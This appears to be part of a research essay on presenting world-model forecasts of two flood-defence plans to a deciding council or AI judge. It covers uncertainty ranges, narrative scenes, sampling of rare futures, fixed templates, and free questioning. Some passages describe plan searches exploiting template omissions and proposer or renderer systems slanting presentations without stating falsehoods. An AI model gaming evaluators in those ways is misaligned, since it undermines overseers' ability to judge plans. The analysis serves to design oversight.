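EFSA has to explain both kinds of uncertainty to officials and the public, and the guidance by Hart and colleagues offers a way to keep them apart. It gives how often something happens as a frequency, and the experts' confidence as a percentage of certainty. In their example, a panel is 90% certain that a virus would affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. For the flood plans, the main steps would be:

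1. Give the outcome spread as a number of futures, with the period it covers.
2. Give the model doubt as a range, together with the engineers' certainty that the truth lies inside it. Include doubts about the model's assumptions, which the rollouts can't reveal.
3. Add a central estimate and say whether it is a mean or a median. (Hart and colleagues avoid the phrase "best estimate" because readers may focus on it too much.)
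4. Keep the numbers even if a word such as "unlikely" follows them, and leave out hedges such as "about", which people interpret differently.
5. Name the main sources of doubt and say what could reduce them.

The result might read: "Our mean estimate is that the wall fails in 20 of 1,000 possible futures over the next 20 years. The engineers are 90% certain that the true figure is between 5 and 60 in 1,000, so Plan A's expected deaths could be from 2.5 to 30. The mean estimate is 10 deaths for Plan A, compared with 11 for Plan B. The plans tie if the wall fails in 22 of 1,000 futures. The main uncertainty is about the ground under the wall, and a survey could reduce that uncertainty."

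Plan B's forecast needs a range too. People tend to prefer a known 30% chance of a gain to one that could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, so showing a range only for the wall would push the council toward Plan B. The two ranges shouldn't be calculated separately, because heavier storms than expected would make both plans worse. The analysts could run both plans through, say, 20 versions of the model and report how many favor each plan.

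Much of the guidance is based on judgment. Hart and colleagues found no study that had tested a statement giving both a range of frequencies and the experts' certainty about that range. Only four of the studies they reviewed clearly involved the officials and interest groups that EFSA normally deals with. The city should therefore ask a few council members to explain the paragraph in their own words before relying on it.

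### Whether all this is too much

A busy council may find two layers of uncertainty harder to use than a single number, and there is some evidence for this. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites research in which ranges for health risks reduced patients' understanding and made them less satisfied with their decisions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which a confidence interval around the benefit of breast screening confused women with less education, though women with more education generally wanted patients to see it. In two other studies, about a fifth of people fixed on an extreme value of a range. A council member who did this could take 30 deaths as the forecast for the wall.

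But extra information about uncertainty seems to help when it bears directly on the decision. People who received a temperature range with its probability were more decisive about issuing weather warnings than people who received a single number, perhaps because they could better tell when a dangerous temperature was likely. In another experiment, full sentences about a study's limitations didn't make readers feel significantly more overloaded.

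EFSA handles the problem by presenting its material in layers, with a short message for everyone, an explanation for interested readers and the full analysis for specialists. The city could do the same and use the 2.2% at which the two plans tie to decide what goes in the top layer. If the engineers' range for the wall were 1% to 2%, Plan A's expected deaths would stay between 5 and 10, so the range could go on the second page as long as Plan B's figure stayed close to 11. A range of 0.5% to 6% includes values that would reverse the ranking, so it belongs on the first page, beside the 2%.

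## Showing futures as scenes and stories

A council can know that the wall fails in 20 of 1,000 possible futures, and how sure the engineers are of that figure, without knowing what a failure would be like. A renderer can show them with a scene, which describes one rollout, or part of one, as events happening to particular people in particular places. One scene might follow a family on the night the sea comes over the wall, and another a bus driver under Plan B who collects the same forty pensioners for the third time in a winter.

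### What a table leaves out

*From Statistics to Individuals* (Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality display that starts as a bar chart. As the viewer zooms in, the bars break up into squares, one per person, and the squares turn into life-sized figures that the viewer can walk among. One version covers bicycle accidents in a region of France. The data showed that one cyclist died during the day in heavy rain, but only a panoramic view of the place revealed that the accident happened in a parking lot.

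The flood table has similar gaps. It has no row for the nights residents spend in shelters, or for couples who end up in different care homes after an evacuation. A council might not think to ask about either until it reads a scene that includes it.

People can also recognize a value in a concrete case before they can state it as a rule. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described how people test their principles against their judgments about particular cases and adjust both until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. A council might sincerely say it wants the fewest deaths, then read about rescue boats passing through a poor district on their way to a rich one and discover that it cares about more than the number of deaths.

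A scene only works if its details come from the forecast. In the bicycle display, the designers matched each figure to the victim's gender and otherwise chose it at random. A language model asked to write a moving account of a flood will readily invent a grandmother, a candle and a dog. It should leave out any detail the world model doesn't track, because a council moved by invented details is no longer judging the plan.

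### Detail and imagination

Adding a detail to a scene cannot make it more probable, since $P(X \text{ and } Y) \le P(X)$. A flood caused by an earthquake, for example, is only one kind of flood. Yet details can make an event seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked some students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. They asked other students for the probability of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average answers (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%, while another put the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of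 Poland at 0.47%.

People make this error less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. This is another reason to write "20 of 1,000 futures" beside a scene of the wall failing.

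Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect even without a detailed story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had people imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. But the outcome has to be easy to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found that people who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch the disease. A scene about "loss of structural integrity" might therefore make the wall's failure seem less likely than a scene about water coming under a kitchen door.

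Medical research offers evidence about showing stories beside numbers, as the council's page would. Ancker and colleagues discuss four experimental findings on how patients' anecdotes affect perceived probability. In three, anecdotes about a bad outcome made it seem more likely, and in the fourth they made no difference. Raising the share of anecdotes with bad outcomes also raised the perceived probability. If the council reads two scenes for Plan A, one with dry streets and one with a failed wall, half the scenes show an outcome that happens in 2% of futures. Ancker and colleagues also report at least moderate evidence that anecdotes affect what people do or intend to do, which they report for only two other formats for single probabilities.

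### One named victim

Scenes have people in them, and research suggests that a single identified person gets more sympathy than a large group. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Some saw a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Others read statistics about millions of hungry people. In a later experiment, a third group got both.

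| Average donation | Rokia | Statistics | Rokia and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (121 people) | $2.83 | $1.17 | – |
| Later experiment (159 people) | $2.38 | $1.14 | $1.43 |

Adding the statistics removed most of Rokia's advantage in donations. A short lesson about the effect also removed most of it, cutting donations to Rokia to $1.36 while leaving donations to the statistical victims almost unchanged at $1.26. If these results are right, putting numbers beside a scene will weaken the reader's response to the scene without making the numbers more moving.

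They may not be right. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in which Maier and colleagues found an effect of zero. Raiyan (2026) points out in *Narrative over Numbers* that the participants in that attempt only imagined donating. Raiyan also cites a meta-analysis of 22 experiments that found an average effect of just 0.10 standard deviations for a single identified victim and almost none for groups. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed in field experiments, where hypothetical money can't be the explanation.

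An identified victim may change what people feel more reliably than what they do. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child affected people's emotions but didn't make them willing to donate more. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), graphics that draw attention to individuals have at best a small effect on people's willingness to help. Voting on a flood plan also differs from donating one's own money, so it would be unwise to assume that one sad story will swing a human council's vote.

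Some language models are more susceptible. Raiyan gave 16 models versions of the Rokia experiment with an imaginary $5. On average, they allocated $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical victims, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. But results ranged widely, from Kimi K2.5, which gave the identified victim $1.18 more, to GPT-5.2, which gave the statistical victims $0.68 more. Newer models have replaced many of these, but the variation suggests that a city should test the model it plans to use as a judge.

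Raiyan also tried several remedies, with sometimes surprising results:

- Asking models to think step by step increased the effect from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. Asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar removed it.
- Showing the girl and the statistics together halved the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. But when models had to divide one budget between the two, they still gave $2.47 to the girl and $1.28 to the others.
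- Telling models about the effect left donations to the identified victim unchanged and reduced donations to the statistical victims.

The instruction about lives per dollar works by telling the judge what to value. That may be fine for a charity that has already decided to save as many lives as possible, but a city that wants the judge's own view of the flood plans would be deciding part of the question in advance if it used this instruction.

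Models gave almost the same amount after reading a story about eight identified victims ($3.59) as after reading about one ($3.60). A scene with eight deaths might have no more influence on an AI judge than a scene with one. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that reading narratives also made language models less accurate on moral questions, especially when the narrative resembled the question. Some models began to reject harmless everyday behavior, and others became unstable in both directions.

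Naming the dead in a forecast can also mislead readers, because the victims of a future flood have not yet been determined. Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people gave more toward a house for a needy family when the charity had already chosen the family than when it had yet to choose, although donors learned nothing about the family in either case. If a scene names a 71-year-old woman on a real street as one of the dead, readers will think of her as the person who dies under the plan, but she may survive in every other rollout. "A retired nurse in the harbor district" is almost as easy for the council to picture and doesn't single anyone out.

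### Learning the odds from examples

If single scenes mislead, the renderer could show many and let the council learn the odds from them. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how well people learn probabilities this way. In the study, 100 students in Haifa chose between two options with different payoffs. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked, drawing one random outcome per click, before they chose an option to play for real money.

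One of the six problems resembles the choice between the flood plans. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, people who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes counted for more than their probabilities warranted, while people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes counted for less. Plan A, the wall, is the gamble here, so a council that samples futures would tend to favor it more than a council that reads the table.

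Much of this gap arises because people stop sampling too soon. The students drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, split between two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap.

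The wall shows how serious this can be. If the council reads ten randomly drawn futures of Plan A, the probability that none of them contains a failure is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, it needs $n$ futures such that

$$0.98^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3.$$

That means reading 149 futures, which would take about five hours at two minutes each. By contrast, more than 99% of random sets of ten Plan B futures will include at least one with 20 deaths. So four out of five councils would see the wall hold and people die under Plan B in every future they read, and would reasonably conclude that the wall is better in every respect.

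Larger samples don't completely solve the problem. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained even when sampling error was almost eliminated, and that people seemed to weigh probabilities differently when they chose between a risky option and a safe one. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) also argues that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error explains. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) suggests that part of the difference arises because someone who reads a true probability can know which option is better on average, while someone who has only a sample can't be sure. A language model could easily read 149 accounts, but it might still weigh the rare ones differently from a stated 2%.

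### Which futures to show

A council has time for only a few scenes, so somebody has to pick them. The table compares five methods.

| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely future | No deaths | 5 deaths | Leaves out the wall's failure |
| Ten random futures | Probably no deaths in any | About six with 5 deaths and four with 20 | Misses the failure or shows it too often |
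| One future per cluster of similar ones | One with no deaths, one with 500 | One with 5 deaths, one with 20 | Gives rare and common futures equal space |
| One future from each of ten probability bands | Ten with no deaths | Six with 5 deaths, four with 20 | Always misses the failure |
| A typical future and one from the worst 1% | One with no deaths, one with 500 | One with 5 deaths, one with 20 | Makes the failure look common |

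FOREWARN showed the most likely future for its robot arm, a method that suits cases where the other futures are much the same. If the scenes are drawn at random instead, nobody can claim they were picked to favor one future. But no sample of ten can show a 2% chance of failure in the right proportion. The failure appears exactly once in about 17% of such samples, and it then makes up a tenth of the scenes, five times its real share.

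To use probability bands, a program sorts the rollouts from fewest deaths to most, cuts the list into equal parts and takes the middle rollout from each. With ten bands, the last band contains 80 futures in which the wall holds and 20 in which it fails, so its middle rollout has no deaths. With fifty bands, the last band contains exactly the 20 failures, so one scene in fifty shows a failed wall, which is the right proportion. Fifty rollouts drawn at random would include no failures 36% of the time. Reading 49 accounts of an intact wall would be tedious, so the city could print fifty small pictures in a row and write out only one scene of each kind.

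Clusters depend on what the program counts as similar. If it compares deaths, it will separate the 20 failures from the rest. If it compares traffic, house prices and hundreds of other details, it may group the failures with other stormy futures and pick an example in which the wall holds. A rule that always includes a scene from the worst 1% avoids this. The program should choose at random among the qualifying rollouts, because otherwise a renderer who dislikes the wall could pick the one in which a school floods.

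*Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* (Caton, Aird and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that doctors use to tell patients a best-case, a worst-case and a most likely story for each of two treatments. In a pilot with 30 older patients and 16 doctors and other staff, patients whose doctors used the tool were less likely to start dialysis and more likely to be referred to palliative care. The pilot was small and compared results before and after training in the tool, so other changes could have contributed. Even if the stories caused the shift, they may have done so by helping patients understand what dialysis would be like, or by frightening them with the worst case.

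Each flood plan should probably get a typical scene and a tail scene, all four of similar length and each labeled with a probability. The label should describe the kind of future, because the exact events in a scene will almost certainly never happen. For Plan A's tail scene, it might read, "The wall fails in 20 of 1,000 possible futures. This is one of them." For Plan B's matching scene, it would read, "20 people die in 400 of 1,000 possible futures." Without these labels, a council could easily think the two scenes are equally likely.

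A label won't cancel the scene's influence, since patients' anecdotes changed perceptions even when they were shown alongside the numbers. The display that Chauvergne and colleagues built may help, because a viewer who has just stood among the victims can zoom out and see how small a part of the chart those victims occupy. The researchers tested it only in a qualitative study, so it is still unclear whether zooming out makes people's judgments more accurate.

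### Scenes without probabilities

In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) propose describing climate risk through physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold, such as a particular storm in a warmer world. They deliberately assign no probability to a storyline in advance, and instead ask what would drive the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

The case for storylines rests partly on psychology, since people respond to events more readily than to distributions. Storylines also suit the way planners work. A hospital manager can start from a weak point, such as generators in the basement, and work backward to the combination of tide, rain and power failure that would flood them. And climate models often disagree about regional changes, such as where storms will go, so a precise probability may imply knowledge that nobody has. Separate storylines can describe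 each possible change without giving odds.

The usual objection to presenting scenarios without probabilities is that readers will supply their own. Schneider (2001) made this argument in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* about emissions scenarios that the IPCC had published without probabilities, warning that policymakers would have to guess which ones to take seriously. Morgan and Keith (2008) argue in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* that a detailed storyline seems more probable than it is and makes it harder to think of other futures, which suggests that policymakers would guess badly.

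Both sides are right about different decisions. An engineer designing the hospital needs to know that the basement can flood, and moving the generators upstairs may be cheap enough that the exact probability hardly matters. The council has to choose between plans that are equally good if the wall fails in 22 of 1,000 futures, and a scene can't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than that. If the engineers doubt their 2%, the label can give their range of 5 to 60 in 1,000. For a disaster that the world model never produces, such as two record storms in one week, the label could read, "None of the 1,000 futures contains this, but our engineers think it is physically possible."

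## Fixed templates or questions from the judge

Figures, ranges and scenes can reach the council in two ways. The city can print the same set for every plan, or it can let council members ask for whatever they want to know. With a template, the procedure is:

1. Before anyone has seen a forecast, the city fixes the outcomes, the statistics, their order, the units and any graphics.
2. The world model produces a forecast for each plan.
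3. A program fills in the same form for every plan.
4. The judge reads the completed forms and gives a verdict.

The alternative is to use judge-directed queries, which are questions about the forecast that the judge chooses and the system answers:

1. The judge reads a short description of each plan and a list of what the world model tracks.
2. The judge asks a question, such as how many people lose their homes.
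3. The system turns the question into a calculation, runs it on the rollouts for every plan, and reports the results.
4. The judge asks another question, or stops and gives a verdict.

A fixed template makes it hard for a plan's promoters to leave out an awkward figure, but the council learns only what the template's designers thought to include. If the council asks its own questions instead, it can draw on all 40 billion records, though it might not ask the question that matters.

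### Trials of templates

Most of the evidence for templates comes from medicine. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page table that shows how often each benefit and side effect occurs with and without a drug. Schwartz and Woloshin had found that only 13% of the drug advertisements in popular American magazines gave any data on benefits. Someone still has to choose which trials and outcomes go into the table, so they wrote a handbook for the task and tested it with seven reviewers from the US Food and Drug Administration.

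A fixed row for benefits can reveal results that embarrass a seller. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the drug's two main trials, analyzed together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. It also gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes two randomized trials of the box that Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published in 2009. The table below compares them with two trials of other templates. In *Summary-of-Findings Tables in Cochrane Reviews Improved Understanding and Rapid Retrieval* (2010), Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman added a table of main results to a long medical review. In *Risk communication in tables versus text* (2020), Brick, McDowell and Freeman gave 2,305 people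 in Britain facts about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccines.

| Template | What the comparison group received | Measure | With template | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box for heartburn drugs | Advertisements and the standard list of risks | Chose the better drug | 68% | 31% |
| Box for heart drugs | Advertisements and the standard list of risks | Knew how much a drug cut heart attacks | 72% | 9% |
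| Table of main results | The same review without the table | Found the risk without treatment | 93% | 44% |
| Fact box | The same facts in prose | Questions answered correctly | 80% | 70% |

Much of the variation comes from what the comparison groups were given. In the drug trials, they never received the figures for benefit, and 65% of the heart-drug comparison group overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. Those trials show that data work better than advertising. In Rosenbaum and colleagues' trial, the readers had the full review, but those without the table took an average of four minutes to find key information, compared with 90 seconds for those with it. Only 33 people took part in that comparison. Brick and colleagues kept the content the same, so their gap of ten percentage points is the best estimate here of what a table's layout contributes.

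The better layout didn't change what people decided. In Brick and colleagues' study, 63% of participants who saw the table said they would recommend the treatment to a relative, as did 61% of those who read the prose. Both groups had forgotten most of the facts six weeks later, when the table group answered 30% of questions correctly and the prose group 28%. A council should therefore have the completed template in front of it when it votes.

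Adding a table doesn't always help readers understand evidence. In *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*, Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013) presented evidence to health professionals at a workshop in Kenya held to write national guidelines. According to *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review of such studies, adding a table of main results didn't improve understanding, and the odds of a correct answer were lower with the table (an odds ratio of 0.59), though the difference could be due to chance. In a trial from the same review that compared two versions of a results table, one version raised the share of people who could work out the difference between two risks by 63 percentage points. A city should therefore test its template before settling on it.

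The largest body of evidence covers patient decision aids, which are pamphlets, videos or websites that explain a medical choice. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research. People who used an aid were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, based on the 25 trials that measured this. They also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. The review found no difference in how much people regretted their decisions.

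The comparison groups in these trials received "usual care", which could mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of medical guidelines, information on another topic, or nothing. The review therefore provides little evidence on whether a template works better than free questioning. Besides presenting data, decision aids also help patients work out what matters to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* describes them as a supplement to a consultation with a doctor, so many patients could presumably read the aid and then ask questions.

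### What a template leaves out

If the city's template gives only the mean, the median and the 95th percentile of flood deaths, Plan A looks better on all three. The council learns of the 2% chance of disaster only if a member asks something like "How often do more than 100 people die?"

A very careful reader could have predicted this. Plan A averages 10 deaths per rollout over 1,000 rollouts, or 10,000 deaths in total. When the rollouts are sorted from fewest deaths to most, the 950th has none, so all 10,000 deaths fall in the last 50, an average of 200 each. Few council members will do this calculation, so a template shouldn't rely on them to do it.

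Medical templates have similar gaps. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials, found that the aids gave most of the crucial information about benefits and harms but usually left out the properties of the screening tests. A man could therefore read about the benefits of screening without learning how much to trust a positive result.

Readers' comments can reveal what a template is missing. Of the 1,519 people who left comments in the trial by Brick and colleagues, 5% wanted more detail about the treatments or outcomes, such as how severe a side effect was. A few raised antibiotic resistance or herd immunity, which affect people other than the patient. Others complained that the information gave no source. The researchers had written a line naming the sources, but the survey company accidentally dropped it from the template, so it was missing from every copy,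 and the researchers didn't notice.

An automated search can find many plans that exploit the same omission in a template. Suppose one plan in 1,000 gets excellent figures by sending floodwater into villages that the template doesn't cover. A search through a million plans will find about 1,000 such plans, and they may take most of the top places. If the council rejects the top plan, the next one may have the same flaw, so the city has to add deaths in the villages to the template and run the search again.

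Fixed explanations can make up for some weaknesses in the listed figures. Schwartz and Woloshin describe a trial in which people chose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that only lowered cholesterol. Of those given a brief explanation that indirect measures like cholesterol may not reflect real benefits, 71% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those not given it. The flood template could similarly include a warning that the official register of flood deaths may miss people who die weeks later in shelters. But template writers can only warn about problems they already know of.

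### How judges choose their questions

A judge who can ask anything may mainly ask questions that are likely to confirm what the judge already believes. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and let them test other sets of three numbers to discover it. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two and tested only sets that fitted this guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them each time that the set followed the rule, and they grew more confident, although the rule was only that the numbers had to increase. Testing a set such as 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was wrong.

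People also prefer to read what they agree with. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies in which people could choose their information, and found a moderate preference (0.36 standard deviations) for information that supported their existing views.

Both habits could mislead the flood council even if every answer it receives is correct. Here are the answers to one question with three thresholds.

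| How often do more than this many people die? | Plan A (sea wall) | Plan B (raised buildings and evacuation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 40% |
| 100 | 2% | 0% |

Plan A looks better at any threshold below 20, and Plan B at any threshold from 20 to 499. A member who likes the wall might ask about 0 and 10, get two answers that favor it, and stop. The system could prevent this by answering every question about a threshold with the whole table. It should also answer every question for both plans, because questions like "How often does the wall fail?" and "How many people die during evacuations?" could otherwise lead the council to examine only one plan.

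### Interactive graphics

Some studies have let readers explore risks for themselves. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 181 studies of graphics about health risks, of which only 24 used animation or interaction. Overall, these 24 gave no strong evidence that animated or interactive graphics improve understanding, perceptions of risk or behavior more than static ones do.

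One of the graphics let people spin a dial to see what might happen to a patient after treatment. Another let them click on squares to find out which ones hid a person with the disease. Others used moving icons to illustrate chance, or asked readers to draw their own bar charts. In one experiment, moving icons lowered performance when people compared two risks, and in another, people who made their own graph were less able to pick the best treatment. Ancker and colleagues suggest that movement and clicking may distract people from the size of the probability.

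Some studies did find benefits, but several compared an interactive graphic with numbers alone, so any graphic might have helped. One that compared it with a static graphic had only 36 participants, all university students. The results were more encouraging in a trial cited by Riches, Johnson and colleagues (2026) in *The Meaning of Screening*, in which 73 pregnant women learned about genetic screening from either an interactive app or a brochure. The app's users scored 21.4 out of 23 on a knowledge test, compared with 19.6 for the brochure's readers. In a newer version of the app, users choose which of several islands to visit for facts, other patients' experiences or an explanation of results. Riches and colleagues interviewed 17 users. About half said that the app supported a decision they had already made, and one had used it to convince her husband.

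None of the interactive graphics in Ancker and colleagues' review let people ask whatever they liked. The closest were two risk calculators, which let people change their own risk factors and see how their chance of colorectal cancer or diabetes changed. People who used the calculators didn't perceive their risk significantly more accurately than people who read similar information without one. But users couldn't ask about outcomes the calculators didn't cover. The review is therefore only weak evidence against letting the council ask questions, though it is a good reason not to spend much on animated flood charts.

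### Systems that answer questions about rollouts

To support free questioning, a system has to understand a question and find the answer in the rollouts. Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, built a system called UNIVERSE that answers questions about video from a world model of a computer game. The researchers tested it as follows:

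1. A program cuts each rollout into clips of 14 frames and pairs each clip with six questions about what a character is doing or which character it is. Some questions are yes-or-no, some are multiple-choice, and some are open-ended.
2. UNIVERSE, an adapted vision-language model, looks at eight frames spread evenly through the clip.
3. It answers each question five times, and the most common answer counts.
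4. Two people grade each answer, and a third settles any disagreement.

On the game map used to adapt the model, UNIVERSE scored 75% on actions and 90% on characters. On six maps it hadn't seen, it scored 66% to 83% on actions. Adapting the model was essential, since none of the off-the-shelf models that the researchers tried scored above 30% on actions in real footage of the game. UNIVERSE uses a small model by today's standards, and a current one would probably do better.

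Accuracy also depended on which frames the model received. With only two frames per clip, it answered 83% of open-ended questions about actions correctly when the frames were evenly spaced, but 65% when they were the first two. If the flood system read only the first few years of each rollout, it would similarly miss a wall that fails in year 17.

Hendriksen and colleagues wrote the questions for UNIVERSE in advance, so the test is more like a template than a free conversation. They also say that their questions don't cover goals, causes or interactions between several characters, and that long rollouts remain difficult, but a council would ask about all of these.

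The more questions a judge asks, the more likely it is that at least one answer is wrong. If each answer has a 75% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all right is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. With 90% accuracy, it is 35%.

The flood system can do better because its rollouts are records instead of video. A language model can translate the council's question into a database query, and an ordinary program can do the counting. The main risk is a bad translation. The query for "How many people die?" might count only residents, or only people who drown. The system should therefore attach a note to each answer stating what it counted, such as "City residents who die in a flood or within 30 days of one. People outside the city are not included." It must also be able to reply that the world model doesn't track something, since the language model might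 otherwise invent a plausible figure.

### Which question to ask first

A council with time for only a few questions should start with those most likely to improve its decision. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is how much better the judge expects to do by choosing after the answer instead of before it. If $D_a$ is the number of deaths under plan $a$ and the judge wants to minimize expected deaths, the value of a question is

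$$\min_a E[D_a] - E\left[\min_a E[D_a \mid \text{answer}]\right].$$

The first term is the expected number of deaths if the judge chooses now, and the second is the expected number if the judge chooses after hearing the answer. The ground survey cut expected deaths from 10 to 7.15, so its value by this formula was 2.85 expected deaths avoided.

Suppose the template covers only flood deaths inside the city, and the council is considering two questions. The first is whether the wall would push water into nearby villages. The council thinks there is a 10% chance of this and, if so, Plan A would cause 8 more expected deaths. The second is whether people would die later in Plan B's shelters. The council thinks there is a 50% chance of this and, if so, Plan B would cause 2 more expected deaths. Before asking either question, the council expects 10.8 deaths under Plan A and 12 under Plan B, so it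 would choose Plan A.

If the council asks about the villages, there is a 90% chance that it will learn they are safe and keep Plan A, with 10 expected deaths. There is a 10% chance that it will learn they aren't. Plan A would then have 18 expected deaths, and the council would switch to Plan B, with 12. The value of the question is

$$10.8 - (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 12) = 0.6 \text{ deaths}.$$

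If the council asks about the shelters, it will learn that Plan B has either 11 or 13 expected deaths. Both are higher than Plan A's 10.8, so the council will choose Plan A either way, and the question has no value for this decision. Only the village question can change the choice, even though the shelter question is five times as likely to reveal bad news. The council should recalculate each question's value after every answer, because a new figure for one plan can make a previously useless question decisive.

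This ranking assumes that the council cares only about expected deaths. If the council especially wants to avoid mass-casualty floods, the question about more than 100 deaths might come first. Since nobody has written down the council's values in full, the analysts could rank the questions under several plausible sets of values and start with the questions that rank high under all of them.

A program with access to the rollouts can calculate thousands of answers and show the council the ones that would reverse the ranking of the plans under some reasonable set of values. This would save the council time, but it would also give a lot of influence to whoever decides which values are reasonable.

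### A template first, then questions

The city can combine the two designs, and it can also invite questions from a third party, such as the villages outside the city.

| Design | When does the council learn about the floods that kill 500? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Template with mean, median and 95th percentile | Only if a member works it out | Repeats its authors' oversights |
| Council's questions only | If a member asks about large floods | Members may look only for support |
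| Template, then council's questions | If a member asks about large floods | Members may think the template covers everything important |
| Template, council's questions, then a third party's | If a member or the third party asks | Takes the most time |

The last design has the best chance of exposing a bad plan, though there is little direct evidence for it. The Kenyan workshop tested a "graded-entry" format, similar to the first part of this design, that leads readers from a short summary to the full review. Participants found it clearer and more accessible than the review alone, but they didn't understand the evidence better. The design may add little time, since Stacey and colleagues found that using a decision aid during a medical consultation lengthened it by only 1.5 minutes on average.

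For the flood plans, the combined procedure could work like this:

1. Council members write down their questions before they see any figures, so that the template doesn't decide for them what matters.
2. They read the completed template for Plan A, Plan B and doing nothing.
3. They ask the questions on their lists and any new ones. The system answers each for all three options, with the same units and denominator.
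4. A third party adds questions that the council didn't ask.
5. The system logs every question, the exact calculation and the answer.

The third party could draw its questions at random from a list written by residents, engineers and neighboring villages. Suppose the list has 200 questions, and 20 of them would expose a serious flaw in a plan. If the third party draws 10, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will expose the flaw. The program that searches for plans shouldn't have access to the list. If it did, it could look for plans that do well on all 200 questions, and the list would work like a long fixed template.

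People can't ask questions about each of a million plans, so the city would use the template to pick a shortlist and ask questions only about the plans on it. If a question reveals a flaw, the city can add a row to the template and search again, but it will then need new questions for the next shortlist.

The log protects the council from selective reporting. An adviser who wants the wall could ask the system 40 questions in private and bring only the three answers that most favor it to the meeting. With a complete log, the council can see the other 37. The log also helps the city improve the template. If several councils have had to ask about deaths in shelters, the next version should include them.

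## Who should control the rendering

Someone has to write the template, pick the scenes and turn the council's questions into calculations. If a firm that builds sea walls did this, it could put the wall's 98% chance of no deaths in the headline and its worst case on page nine without stating anything false.

The city has five candidates for the job.

| Who controls the rendering | For | Against |
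|---|---|---|
| The proposer (the firm or AI system behind the plan) | Knows the plan best | Wants approval |
| The world model's operator | Knows what the model tracks and where it is weak | Wants the model to look accurate, so may play down doubts |
| A separate renderer with no stake | Gains nothing from either verdict | Knows less about the plan, and somebody has to choose and pay it |
| Two renderers who want opposite verdicts | Each has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out | May confuse the judge and ignore third parties |
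| The judge | Knows its own values | May look only for support, and can't ask about what it hasn't thought of |

If language models fill these roles, separating the roles doesn't guarantee independence. A proposer and a renderer built on the same model may overlook the same things.

### How a truthful renderer can get bad plans approved

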